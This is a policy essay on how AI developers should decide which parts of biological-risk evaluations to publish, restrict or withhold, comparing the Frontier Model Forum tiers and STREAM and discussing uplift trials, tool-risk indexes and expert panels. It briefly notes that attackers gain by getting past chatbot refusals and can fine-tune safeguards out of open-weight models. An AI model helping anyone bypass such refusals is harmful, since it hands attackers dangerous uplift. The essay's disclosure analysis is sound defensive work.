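Sceptics reply that attackers rarely fail for lack of information. Making a weapon takes practical skill, equipment and a team, and a document supplies none of these. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and technology, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center, it obtained only a harmless strain of the organism it wanted and failed to spread even that effectively. State programmes with expert teams also had to abandon some lines of research. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that physical production remained a bottleneck and that AI models for biology did nothing to remove it.

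Aum is also a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because the cult did make a chemical weapon and used it to attack the Tokyo subway. Harmouch rejects the argument in al-Qaeda's case too, saying that intelligence work and military pressure stopped the group, not a lack of technical capability. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda obtained the organism that the Combating Terrorism Center says the group's first scientist could not get. If Harmouch is right, the skill barrier has protected people less than the sceptics think.

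The sceptics also argue that hiding what is already public achieves little. Lewis and colleagues largely agree, and add that late attempts at secrecy can make things worse. A public row over whether to release a finding, like the one over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012, draws attention to the finding and reveals to attackers which approaches worry the experts.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with part of this. They think researchers should disregard the arguments that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature and that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, every developer could use the same excuses, and together they would publish all the dangerous information in small pieces.

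Lewis and colleagues' test works better for facts that are in every textbook, since no policy across the field could make them secret again. Shevlane and Dafoe's question works better for facts that are obscure or about to become public. Much "public" information is obscure. Al-Zawahiri, for example, needed someone to fetch the journal articles. Lewis and colleagues also expect obscure facts to matter more when the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never find even an easy piece of information on their own. If Larch collected fifty published facts into one table and marked the important ones, the table itself would be new.

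### What better AI models change

A capable chatbot can now do much of that fetching and sorting. Brent and McKelvey go further and dispute that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and argue that language models can describe what makes such projects succeed. In their dialogues, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult biological task.

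Someone who gets accurate guidance in a dialogue may still fail in the laboratory. The novices in Active Site's trial showed no significant gain there, but they used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's assessment of the newer Mythos 5.1 is more worrying. Specialised tools may also remove some of the skilled work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes models that increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments. A year earlier, the National Academies thought the data were too sparse to design new pathogens this way. The argument from skill is weaker than it was when most of the sceptics made it, though it still has some force.

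Better models make it less useful to withhold scattered public facts, because an attacker can ask a chatbot to find them. They also make it more dangerous to publish a hint, because a chatbot can supply what the hint leaves out. People with less skill can then act on a vague description, which extends the Goldilocks zone downwards. Lewis and colleagues suggested that scientists could sometimes protect a finding by writing in jargon that only professionals easily understand, but they warned that this might not last, and a chatbot can explain the jargon.

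Textbook facts in a published assessment therefore help an attacker less than they did, while overlooked ideas, rankings and weaknesses in safeguards help more. This assumes that the chatbot will answer; if it reliably refuses, the attacker has to read journals instead. As models become more useful, an attacker gains more from learning how to get past a refusal, or which model doesn't refuse.

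## Which parts of an assessment can be public, and which should be restricted?

Two published guides answer this question in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum issued its reporting tiers in March 2025, and McCaslin and colleagues issued STREAM that August. The Forum started from the harm a report might do, while McCaslin and colleagues started from what an outsider needs to check a report. Agreement between the two guides is therefore some evidence that a recommendation is sound, although STREAM cites the tiers and so isn't fully independent of them.

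### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum divides the contents of a biological assessment into eighteen items and uses three tiers of access. Tier 1 is open to anyone. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, trusted researchers, important suppliers and rival AI developers. Tier 3 is for the few parties who have to act on the information, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

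| Item | Tier | Reason for the tier | Do the results change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1 | Shows what the test was for without sensitive detail | No |
| Scientific domain | 1 | Gives context for the results | Only for the sub-field |
| Outline of the test method | 1 | Lets outside experts judge the test | No |
| Methods for public benchmarks | 1 | Public discussion improves them | No |
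| Participants' background | 1 | Shows possible biases | Sometimes, for the details |
| Models tested | 1 | Lets others repeat or extend the test | Yes |
| Example tasks | 1 | Makes the results tangible and helps other evaluators | Yes |
| Method of analysis | 1 | Lets scientists check the calculations | Yes |
| Main findings in outline | 1 | Builds trust in safety claims | Yes |
| Results on public benchmarks | 1 | Builds trust in safety claims | No |
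| Limitations of the study | 1 | Prevents misreading and helps later studies | No |
| Fully specified threat models | 2 | Experts need to discuss them, but wider release is risky | Yes |
| Detailed test methods | 2 | May contain hazardous or proprietary material | No |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation | 2 | Experts can improve it, but hazardous results could help attackers | Yes |
| Enhancements to the model | 2 | Others need them to repeat the test, but so might an attacker | Yes |
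| Specific weaknesses of a model | 3 | An attacker could exploit them | Yes |
| Training data that raised biological scores | 3 | Misuse, commercial secrecy and attention hazards | No |
| Private test datasets | 3 | Few people need them to make a decision | No |

Larch could publish most of its document under these rules. It could share the annex no more widely than Tier 2, because the Forum wants threat models for the most severe attacks to stay mostly private, even among trusted experts.

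By default, evaluators should share something more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to publish. Taken literally, this rule would also block some of Tier 1, since even naming a field of science draws a little attention to it. The Forum evidently accepts small hazards there, and the default matters most for items on which experts disagree.

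The brief is inconsistent about whether to name a publicly available model that has a serious weakness. One passage says to name it, because outside security experts could then help to reduce the danger. A later passage says not to name a model with a seriously exploitable weakness, and makes no exception for models that are already available.

The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary and said they would need regular review. Its *Publications* page lists new briefs up to July 2026, but no revised version of the tiers. The second tier has some practical support. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* described plans to use its information-sharing system for material too sensitive to publish. A university biologist with no industry contacts could easily be left out of such a network, however useful their criticism would be.

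### What STREAM requires

STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat (3), construction and marking of the test (9), efforts to draw out the model's abilities (3), the model's results (3), the comparison with humans or another baseline (5), and interpretation (5). McCaslin and colleagues adapted or removed criteria that the experts they consulted considered sensitive. A report gets half a point for the minimum information on a criterion and one point for full information. McCaslin and colleagues think only a report with full marks on every criterion gives outsiders enough to scrutinise. Reed and colleagues later used STREAM to compare recent model reports.

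Most of the criteria can be met without publishing anything an attacker could use. These cover details such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the statistical uncertainty of the scores, and how many days the safety team had to consider the results before release. Four of the criteria concern more sensitive information.

The first concerns the threat model, where a report must state the type of attacker, the route, and the AI capability that would help. STREAM's invented example describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. Their main obstacle is a lack of specialised laboratory skill, so a model that gave them expert laboratory advice would be worrying. Larch's one-page outline has roughly this level of detail. The Forum restricts only fully specified threat models, so Larch could satisfy both guides by publishing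 the outline and restricting the annex.

Both guides also call for an example question, with dangerous words blacked out. The example in STREAM hides the question's subject but shows that a good answer has four parts and that one hidden passage runs to about 600 words. It also states that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. These details help a reader judge how demanding the test is. The guides differ slightly on which question to choose. The Forum prefers a low-risk one, and STREAM calls for a statement of whether the example is representative. The safest of Larch's 300 questions is probably not typical, but Larch can comply with both guides by publishing it and saying how the others differ.

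Score thresholds can mostly be public. Developers should report what score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In STREAM's example, novices score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence of the ability and calls for more tests. An attacker learns nothing from this threshold, and publishing it in advance stops the developer from moving it after seeing the score. The Forum's list doesn't include thresholds, though the Forum wants developers to publish accuracy and general risk levels.

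The guides agree on much once we separate the kind of information from its level of detail. Threat models and test questions each have an outline that outsiders need and a detailed version that they mostly don't, so neither is inherently public or secret.

The guides differ more on what a developer should do about the gaps. McCaslin and colleagues accept sensitive omissions if an independent party's statement covers them. One of their examples mentions tests of 12 threat scenarios that the developer cannot describe, and says these tests supported its overall verdict. Readers then know that the gap exists and roughly how large it is. A developer could follow the Forum's tiers, however, without telling the public that anything was missing.

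### How testers improved the model's performance

The fourth sensitive criterion causes a conflict. Testers can underrate a model by using it badly. To avoid this, they may give it software tools, let it answer several times and keep the best answer, or fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples). The Forum calls such methods "model enhancements", and McCaslin and colleagues call them "elicitation". McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research that found a single such method can raise a model's scores to the level of a much larger model. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

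The Forum put enhancements in Tier 2, though its footnotes record that many experts wanted testers to disclose them publicly. There was not enough consensus, so the Forum chose the more cautious option. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent and general principles such as the use of tools. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, requires much more for full marks, including the process of designing prompts, limits on computing, and a description of the data used for fine-tuning. The Forum would withhold the specifics of such data even from trusted networks. A developer could still follow both guides by using STREAM's exception for sensitive details, but it would have to justify leaving out details that, under the tiers, it would need to justify publishing.

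Each side is right about some techniques. Any attacker might think of asking a model five times and keeping the best answer, so there is little point in hiding it. A dataset that turned a mediocre biology model into a good one would help an attacker much more directly, especially one who can fine-tune a downloaded model. The number of hours spent is a weak substitute for a description of the techniques, since a team can spend 200 hours on the wrong one, but it would let readers see if a team had spent only an afternoon. Larch could reasonably name its general techniques, give the hours and say who chose the fine-tuning data, without releasing the data.

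STREAM doesn't flag a smaller conflict over how much to publish about a model's best result. The invented model in its example averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. Readers need the second number because a single dangerous answer may matter more than the average. But the example also explains how the prompt for that run differed, and says the extra correct answers were mostly in the two most worrying subjects. In a real report, this would show attackers how to phrase their questions. It looks very much like a specific weakness, which belongs in the Forum's third tier. STREAM does warn that hazards may turn up under criteria it hasn't marked, and this seems to be such a case.

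### When the results change the answer

Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the evidence to check the claim, and the tests have found no dangerous ability that publication could reveal. The Forum says that if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level.

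A reassuring result makes it safer to publish the scores, methods and reasoning behind the verdict, but it doesn't make the test items safer to publish. If Larch 4 fails all 300 questions, the correct answers are just as useful to an attacker as if it had passed.

The second half lets readers learn something from what a developer leaves out. If Larch published forty pages on Larch 3 and one paragraph on Larch 4, everyone would guess that Larch 4 had been assessed as higher risk. This does little harm, because the Forum would let Larch publish the risk level anyway, and the missing pages only confirm it.

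Withholding only some results can reveal which topics are dangerous. Suppose Larch publishes a score for each topic but omits every topic on which the model did alarmingly well, along with 5% of the others for ordinary reasons, such as too few questions. If one topic in ten is alarming, then out of 1,000 topics Larch omits 100 alarming ones and 45 others. An attacker who notices a missing topic can be 69% sure (100 out of 145) that the model is dangerous on it, up from 10% beforehand, so the omission itself creates an attention hazard. If Larch never published scores by topic, an attacker could infer nothing from a missing score.

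Larch should therefore settle some questions before it sees the results. For fine details, such as a breakdown by topic, it can choose one level of detail and keep to it whatever the tests find. If that means omitting the breakdown, readers lose it even when the results are reassuring and it would have been harmless and helped them check the claim. For larger decisions, such as how much to write about the methods, Larch can base the choice on the results, since the risk level is public anyway.

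The rule also means that if crossing a threshold justifies a less detailed report, the most capable models will have the least detailed reports. This may not have seemed important in March 2025, but Anthropic and other developers have since released models without being able to rule out dangerous abilities. A developer with weak tests might even declare a crossing "as a precaution" so that it can explain less.

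The Forum's rule is more useful when applied to each claim instead of the whole model. For example, Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons is a claim of inability, so it calls for published evidence, even though its conclusion about known weapons may not. The rule doesn't mention claims that safeguards are strong enough, but these also need outside checking, for the same reason. The evidence for them includes failed and successful attacks, so developers can publish less of it.

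### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

The Forum would allow wider sharing of a model's weakness once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works fairly well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. But a rival's chatbot may have the same weakness, so Larch should find out whether other developers have patched it too.

With an open-weight model, the developer can release a corrected version, but an attacker can keep the old one. The condition "once patched" is therefore never met, and after the 12-month limit the details become public even though the old version still has the weakness. The Forum's brief has no separate rule for these models.

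Keeping gaps in an open-weight model's safeguards secret arguably achieves little, because people who have the weights can experiment in private for as long as they like and can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The sensitive information about such a model is therefore mostly what it can do and which enhancements make it do more. That information may stay sensitive for years. The decision to release it should depend on whether it still gives an attacker an advantage, rather than on its age. It might not if equally good help were available elsewhere or a new defence had made the attack useless.

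Developers can best deal with such a weakness before release, while they can still fix the model or withhold the weights. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for longer forecasts for open-weight models. Reports on any model should cover how its performance might improve over the next three to six months as users find better techniques, and reports on open-weight models should also look 12 to 24 months ahead. Righetti's article for METR makes a similar exception for testing. It proposes large human trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule assumes that the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial has a worrying result, which would be too late for a release that nobody can reverse.

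### Studies designed for publication

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing a test that is harmless to describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example in detail, a laboratory trial by Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well, with the models' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals and equipment but had to work out the methods without instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

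Three of the five tasks together imitate the main stages of a process that could be dangerous with other materials. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so completing them all produced nothing dangerous. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised it.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large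 one unlikely, but there may be no benefit.

The harmless design let the researchers publish much more than they otherwise could have. They released the success criteria for each task, the analysis plan and the computer code. Under the Forum's tiers, the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or be private. Yet the Forum helped to fund this trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. This case suggests that the tiers, which are general advice, are too strict for uplift studies whose tasks are safe.

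Openness is especially useful for a study like this because few groups can repeat it. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year. Righetti argues there that policymakers can't interpret such results properly unless the methods are transparent.

### What the stand-ins leave out

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus its novices tried to make is safer to study because it can't replicate by itself, but is also generally considered simpler to build than a more familiar one. Hong and colleagues list other differences from a real attempt. The novices did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the separate steps into one project. The trial doesn't show whether AI would help a great deal or very little with planning and combining steps.

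Some of the trial's limits are unrelated to safety. The researchers expected 19% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Novices also had to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

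*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) used a different stand-in and got a very different result. It tested novices on eight sets of biological problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with the internet but no AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

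That is a plausible reading, though the studies also differed in their models, participants and measures of success. A developer could truthfully quote either number, and the two would leave very different impressions. Several specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed about uplift studies considered purely digital tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a realistic attack, so they might discount the larger number. But the digital study would be more relevant to an attack in which the computer work is the hard part.

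Even a large effect in the laboratory would not increase risk by the same proportion. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

Larch still has to decide how much to publish about how its harmless task resembles the dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing how the researchers chose the task and whether they consulted specialists, as far as information hazards allow. Hong and colleagues show that a public version can be quite informative, because they say which kinds of work their tasks left out, and readers can use this to judge the study without learning how to do that work. Larch could do the same, and let a restricted audience compare the two tasks step by step.

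## Can actor categories, scoring factors and panel design be published without the scores?

Assessors can often publish how they scored a set of risks and share the scores only with a restricted audience. In 2025, Webster and colleagues wrote the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They published their method and totals, but not the names of the tools they rated. Outsiders can check quite a lot with this information. They can also sometimes use a published method to work out a withheld score, so assessors have to be careful about what they reveal in the method and totals too.

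### How the Global Risk Index rated 57 tools

Zakaria (2026) of RAND Europe describes the method in the slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. It found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. These add up to 1,131, though the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then narrowed these to 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

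RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, then used a composite score to place each tool in one of three bands. Thirteen were red, indicating high concern, and 15 were amber, calling for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Assessors have good reason to rely on published papers for this kind of work. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that testing whether a tool could design a harmful organism would probably be too dangerous and too costly, and suggests that governments regularly survey the literature instead. Such a survey contains few secret facts, but its judgement about which few tools, out of more than a thousand, matter most is sensitive.

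The published Index doesn't name the 57 finalists, so readers can't attach a rating to any of them. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) tried to build on the Index in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, and they interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard. Withholding all 57 names protects more than withholding only the 13 rated red, because even an unrated list of finalists would narrow an attacker's search to a twentieth of the tools the Index team found.

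### What readers can do without the names

The totals are informative by themselves. Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the red tools (8 of 13) were fully open source. The team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers apparently did not restrict the more worrying tools any more than the others. Bengio and colleagues used the figures for red and open-source tools in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* without needing the names of any tools.

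Readers who know the method can also see that 13 of 57, or 23%, is not an estimate of the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous, because the team picked the 57 from the frontier and for variety. The other 1,074 tools have no rating.

Manlangit and colleagues examined whether American and British rules covered the kind of tools that raised concern in the Index. Because they didn't have the list of tools, they took 361 models in one of the eight categories from a public database, and traced 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones. They acknowledge that the database leaves out some influential tools and that their set is only a proxy. They still found that neither country had an enforceable rule that applies when a model produces a design, before anyone makes anything physical. The missing names hardly affect this conclusion, because it concerns a whole category, but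 they would prevent an outsider from checking whether the 13 red tools deserve their rating.

If the scores are withheld, a developer whose tool is rated red won't know unless somebody tells them privately. This matters because few developers seem to have taken precautions on their own. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, in which only 3% had any safeguards.

Withholding tool names may give limited protection. A rough list is not hard to make, since Manlangit's team assembled its candidates for a three-day hackathon, though the team did not try to reproduce the ratings and kept its own files linking tools to risks out of its public code. AI agents could also reduce an attacker's need for a list if they get good at picking the right tool. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents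 and found that they could manage initial interactions with such tools. That is a long way from producing a dangerous design, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of whether agents can do so.

### How a published method can reveal a withheld score

Suppose an institute rates 40 invented tools from 1 to 3 on both capability and availability, then multiplies the two ratings. It publishes the formula and each tool's final score, but withholds the separate ratings.

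| Final score | Possible ratings (capability × availability) | What the score reveals about capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 2 or 2 × 1 | It is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 1 × 3 or 3 × 1 | It is 1 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | It is 2 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 or 3 × 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | It is 3 |

Publishing a named tool's final score amounts to publishing its capability score. A tool that scores 9 must have the highest capability. For other scores, anyone can look up whether the tool is free to download and divide the final score by the availability score. If a tool scores 6 and its availability is 3, its capability is 2.

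Broad bands can still reveal some of the scores. Suppose the institute calls every tool that scores 6 or more "red" and publishes only the colours. If a red tool has an availability of 2, its capability must be 3, since 2 × 2 is only 4.

A count reveals far less. If the institute says only that 9 of the 40 tools are red, a reader who knows all 40 names can give each tool about a 23% chance of being red. But a count for a single category reveals a tool's colour if the category contains only that tool, or if every tool in it is red. To avoid this, the institute can merge small categories or publish only the overall count.

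The Index's own categories are small, with 57 tools in eight categories, or about seven per category, spread over three bands. Because the Index doesn't name the finalists, a reader who learns that a category has one red tool still doesn't know which tools were considered. If a later edition named the finalists, its editors would have to reconsider every breakdown by category.

Another problem with the formula in the example is that it gives the same score to a highly dangerous tool that hardly anyone can get (3 × 1) and a nearly harmless one that anyone can download (1 × 3). Any reader could spot this without seeing the scores, but an institute that also withheld its formula would miss out on this criticism.

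### The planned Risk Index Observatory

RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated successor to the Index. The public will get a website with high-level summaries and charts, while trusted government audiences will get more detailed dashboards and assessments. Eventually, automated searches for new tools will run in close to real time, and a language model will use the tools' technical descriptions to help decide which ones experts should review first.

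Frequent updates to public totals can reveal how an individual tool was rated. Suppose the public site shows 9 red tools out of 40 on Monday and 10 out of 41 on Friday, and only one notable tool came out that week. Readers can guess that the new tool is red. The Observatory could avoid this by updating the government dashboards immediately but the public totals only after assessing several new tools.

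Updating the public version only on a set schedule would depart from advice in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Participants generally agreed that assessors should update a risk model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not just on fixed dates. This is sensible for people who have to act on the results, but it ties each change in the published numbers to a recent event.

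RAND also plans a calculator that will give developers of biological tools a risk estimate and suggested safeguards, based on a tool's characteristics and how they intend to release it. RAND says this will not be a safety certificate. The calculator would give developers some of the feedback they can't get from an Index that doesn't name tools. But if anyone can use the calculator, people can enter the published characteristics of someone else's tool and get a fair approximation of its withheld rating. RAND could reduce the problem by checking who is using it, or by asking for details that only the developer knows.

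Under the plan, a journal editor or research funder deciding about a new tool would apparently see only the public summaries, although they might be able to act earlier than a government.

### Actor levels and severity scales

RAND has also published a method for scoring risks from AI in biological design, as distinct from ranking tools. The method, described in *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) by Adeline E. Williams and co-authors, rates how severe the harm would be and how capable an actor would need to be to cause it.

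Scales for these two factors can nearly always be public. Larch could define its actor categories by training, money and equipment, and each level of severity by the number of people harmed. Readers could then find gaps. For example, a skilled scientist who works alone fits neither Larch's "lone novice" nor its "small trained group", and Larch may have overlooked such a person. The definitions don't help attackers, who already know roughly what resources they have.

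The ratings themselves are sensitive, though more so for one factor than the other. Many people often know which outcomes would be worst, but fewer know which of them need the least skill, and the claim that these weapons were simple to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Larch should therefore guard its ratings of required capability more closely than its ratings of severity. It should guard the combination most of all, because an attacker would look for a route rated "very severe, little skill needed".

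Larch can still publish a summary of how AI has changed the capability required. It might say that for 2 of the 12 routes it examined, a small trained group using Larch 4 could now do what previously required a state programme. Governments would learn that the danger had grown and who might now pose it, but not which routes were involved.

### What to publish about an expert panel

Assessors depend on expert judgement for many of these ratings. Jackson and colleagues explain that benchmarks can indicate whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. These catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases to base estimates on. An expert's estimate is often the best evidence available, and readers need to know where it came from.

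The size of the panel and the members' fields are easy to publish. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris with about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions, a questionnaire beforehand, and three sessions on stated topics. This is enough detail for a discussion, but a panel that produces ratings should also explain who chose the members, what they were paid, and whether any of them work for the developer. Stating how many members understood both the subject and AI also helps, because Jackson and colleagues report that such people are rare.

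A report should also say whether all the experts were human, which nobody could use to plan an attack. Some researchers now ask language models to play the part of experts, which is much cheaper. Workshop participants were keen to find out whether this could work, though some were concerned that the approach is new and has little evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues also worry that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed.

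Larch can publish the form of its questions without the details. For example, it can safely publish "How likely is it that a small trained group with Larch 4 would complete this step within a year?" as long as it doesn't identify the step. Readers can see that the question specifies an actor and a time limit, and can object if it omits what help the group would have without Larch 4.

The rule for combining the experts' answers can matter more than anything else in the description. Suppose eight of Larch's nine experts put the chance of an event at 1 in 1,000 and the ninth puts it at 1 in 10. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.2%, twelve times as high. Neither is obviously wrong. The median ignores how extreme the ninth expert's answer is, while the mean comes almost entirely from it. If Larch chooses the rule after seeing the answers, it can pick the one that gives the conclusion it wants,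 so it should settle on a rule beforehand and publish it.

Readers also need to know how widely the ratings varied. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that all nine experts rated a risk at 3, or that four rated it 1, four rated it 5 and one rated it 3. In the second case, the experts disagree sharply and the average matches only one expert's rating. Larch can report that the highest and lowest ratings were typically two points apart, without saying which routes divided the panel most.

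Jackson and colleagues' paper gives the size of the workshop and the fields it covered, but attributes many views to "participants" or "some participants", so readers can't tell whether two people held a view or twenty. Leaving out these numbers is understandable for an open discussion, but it would be a serious omission in an assessment that supported the release of a model.

### Names and individual ratings

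Publishing the experts' names lets readers check their competence and look for conflicts of interest. Larch should usually name people who have seen only material that is public or soon will be, such as an advisory board that commented on the study's design.

Larch should usually withhold the names of people who have read the annex. They know things an attacker wants to know, and al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist was the fastest way to a weapon. A name can also reveal the subject of the assessment. If one panel member is known for work on a single obscure problem, readers will guess that the problem is in the annex. A precise description of the person's field can have the same effect, so "microbiology" is safer than the exact speciality. Larch could show the full list to an independent body, which could then confirm publicly that the members were qualified and state how many had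 ties to the company.

Individual ratings also need protection because an expert who works with AI developers may hesitate to give an alarming answer if their name will appear next to it. Removing the names may not be enough on a small panel. If Larch publishes average ratings by field and the panel has only one chemist, the chemistry average is that chemist's rating. Larch could publish anonymous ratings of the overall risk level, without listing the experts' fields, and keep the ratings for each route restricted.

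### Sharing a risk model's structure

A risk model breaks a possible harm into parts, such as how often someone tries to cause it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage would follow. The model's structure is the list of parts and how they affect each other, and its values are the numbers assigned to them. Workshop participants suggested that the structure is often more useful to share than the values, which may be more sensitive and apply less well to other situations.

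A reviewer who saw only the structure of a risk model could notice that it assumes the steps of an attack are independent, and warn that the estimate might be several times too low. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. But if the same skill decides all three, anyone who completes the first will complete the others, and the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others.

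Correcting the problem is harder because it requires estimating many more numbers from very little data. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was always worth it and thought it could create a false impression of accuracy.

However, the structure isn't always safe to publish. Participants also wanted to share some structural components, along with detailed scenarios and values, only with trusted technical bodies. The two views are consistent if the risk of publishing a structure depends on how finely it divides an attack. Anyone could guess "acquire, produce, release". A diagram with 60 boxes, each a specific task that depends on the ones before it, is close to Larch's annex even if every number is missing. The Forum's distinction between an outline and a fully specified threat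 model applies here too.

Publishing some of the values can reveal the rest, as it can with tool scores. If Larch gives the overall chance as 12.5% and says that two of the three independent steps have a 50% chance each, readers can calculate the third. Larch would do better to publish the overall level and how much it changes when the inputs do. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing this, and Larch could report that the level stays "moderate" across the whole range of its experts' estimates. It should be more careful about naming the input that changes the result most, because that may be the obstacle an attacker most needs to overcome.

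## How does an organisation decide in a particular case?

General guides sort an assessment's contents by type, but Larch still has to decide whether to publish particular sentences and numbers. For each extra detail, it can apply the marginal test, which compares how much the detail would help legitimate readers with how much it would help an attacker, given what is already public. Lewis and colleagues recommend essentially this test, and advise scientists to disclose hazardous information in whatever form puts attackers at the greatest disadvantage.

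### The marginal test

Suppose Larch is writing up its trial, in which 40 volunteers had the chatbot and 40 did not. It could describe the result in more and more detail.

| Detail Larch could add | What it adds for legitimate readers | What it adds for an attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot group did better | The direction of the effect | Almost nothing | Publish |
| 24 of 40 succeeded with the chatbot and 16 of 40 without | The size of the effect, and how uncertain it is | Almost nothing | Publish |
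| The stage of the task where the chatbot helped most | Specialists can judge whether the result applies to the dangerous task | A hint about when to ask a chatbot for help | Restricted audience |
| The advice that got volunteers past that stage | Very little more | Practical know-how that is hard to find elsewhere | Withhold |

Each row adds to the rows above it. Publishing the first two rows would already give the public most of what makes the trial important, so the trial's importance gives Larch little reason to publish the advice as well.

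It is also a mistake to withhold information just because attackers want it, since their interest does not prove that releasing it would do damage. A 2010 RAND study for the US military, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), made this point. The study examined a set of protocols for sharing military data and found no good reason to classify the set as a whole, though some related subsets might need protection.

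How much benefit a detail must offer to justify publishing it depends on the worst thing someone could do with it. In the 2013 toxin case, Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, so the benefit of faster research might justify at least limited disclosure. The 2001 pest-control study raised the possibility of a disaster that would threaten civilisation, so they thought publishing it might need stronger reasons.

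### When to wait

Because Larch can publish a detail later but can't take it back once it's out, waiting is more attractive than it would seem from simply comparing benefits and harms.

Suppose Larch thinks a detail is 90% likely to be harmless, in which case publishing it would do 20 points of good, and 10% likely to be dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 100 points of harm. Publishing now is worth 8 points on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100), so it is better than never publishing. But suppose a three-month review would establish whether the detail is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing from 20 points to 15. Waiting is then worth 13.5 points on average (0.9 × 15), because Larch would publish only if the detail turned out to be harmless. Larch should publish immediately only if the delay would reduce the benefit by more than about 11 points.

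Waiting is useful only if Larch learns something in the meantime that helps it decide. If Larch chooses to wait, it should therefore specify what question it is trying to answer, who will answer it, and by when.

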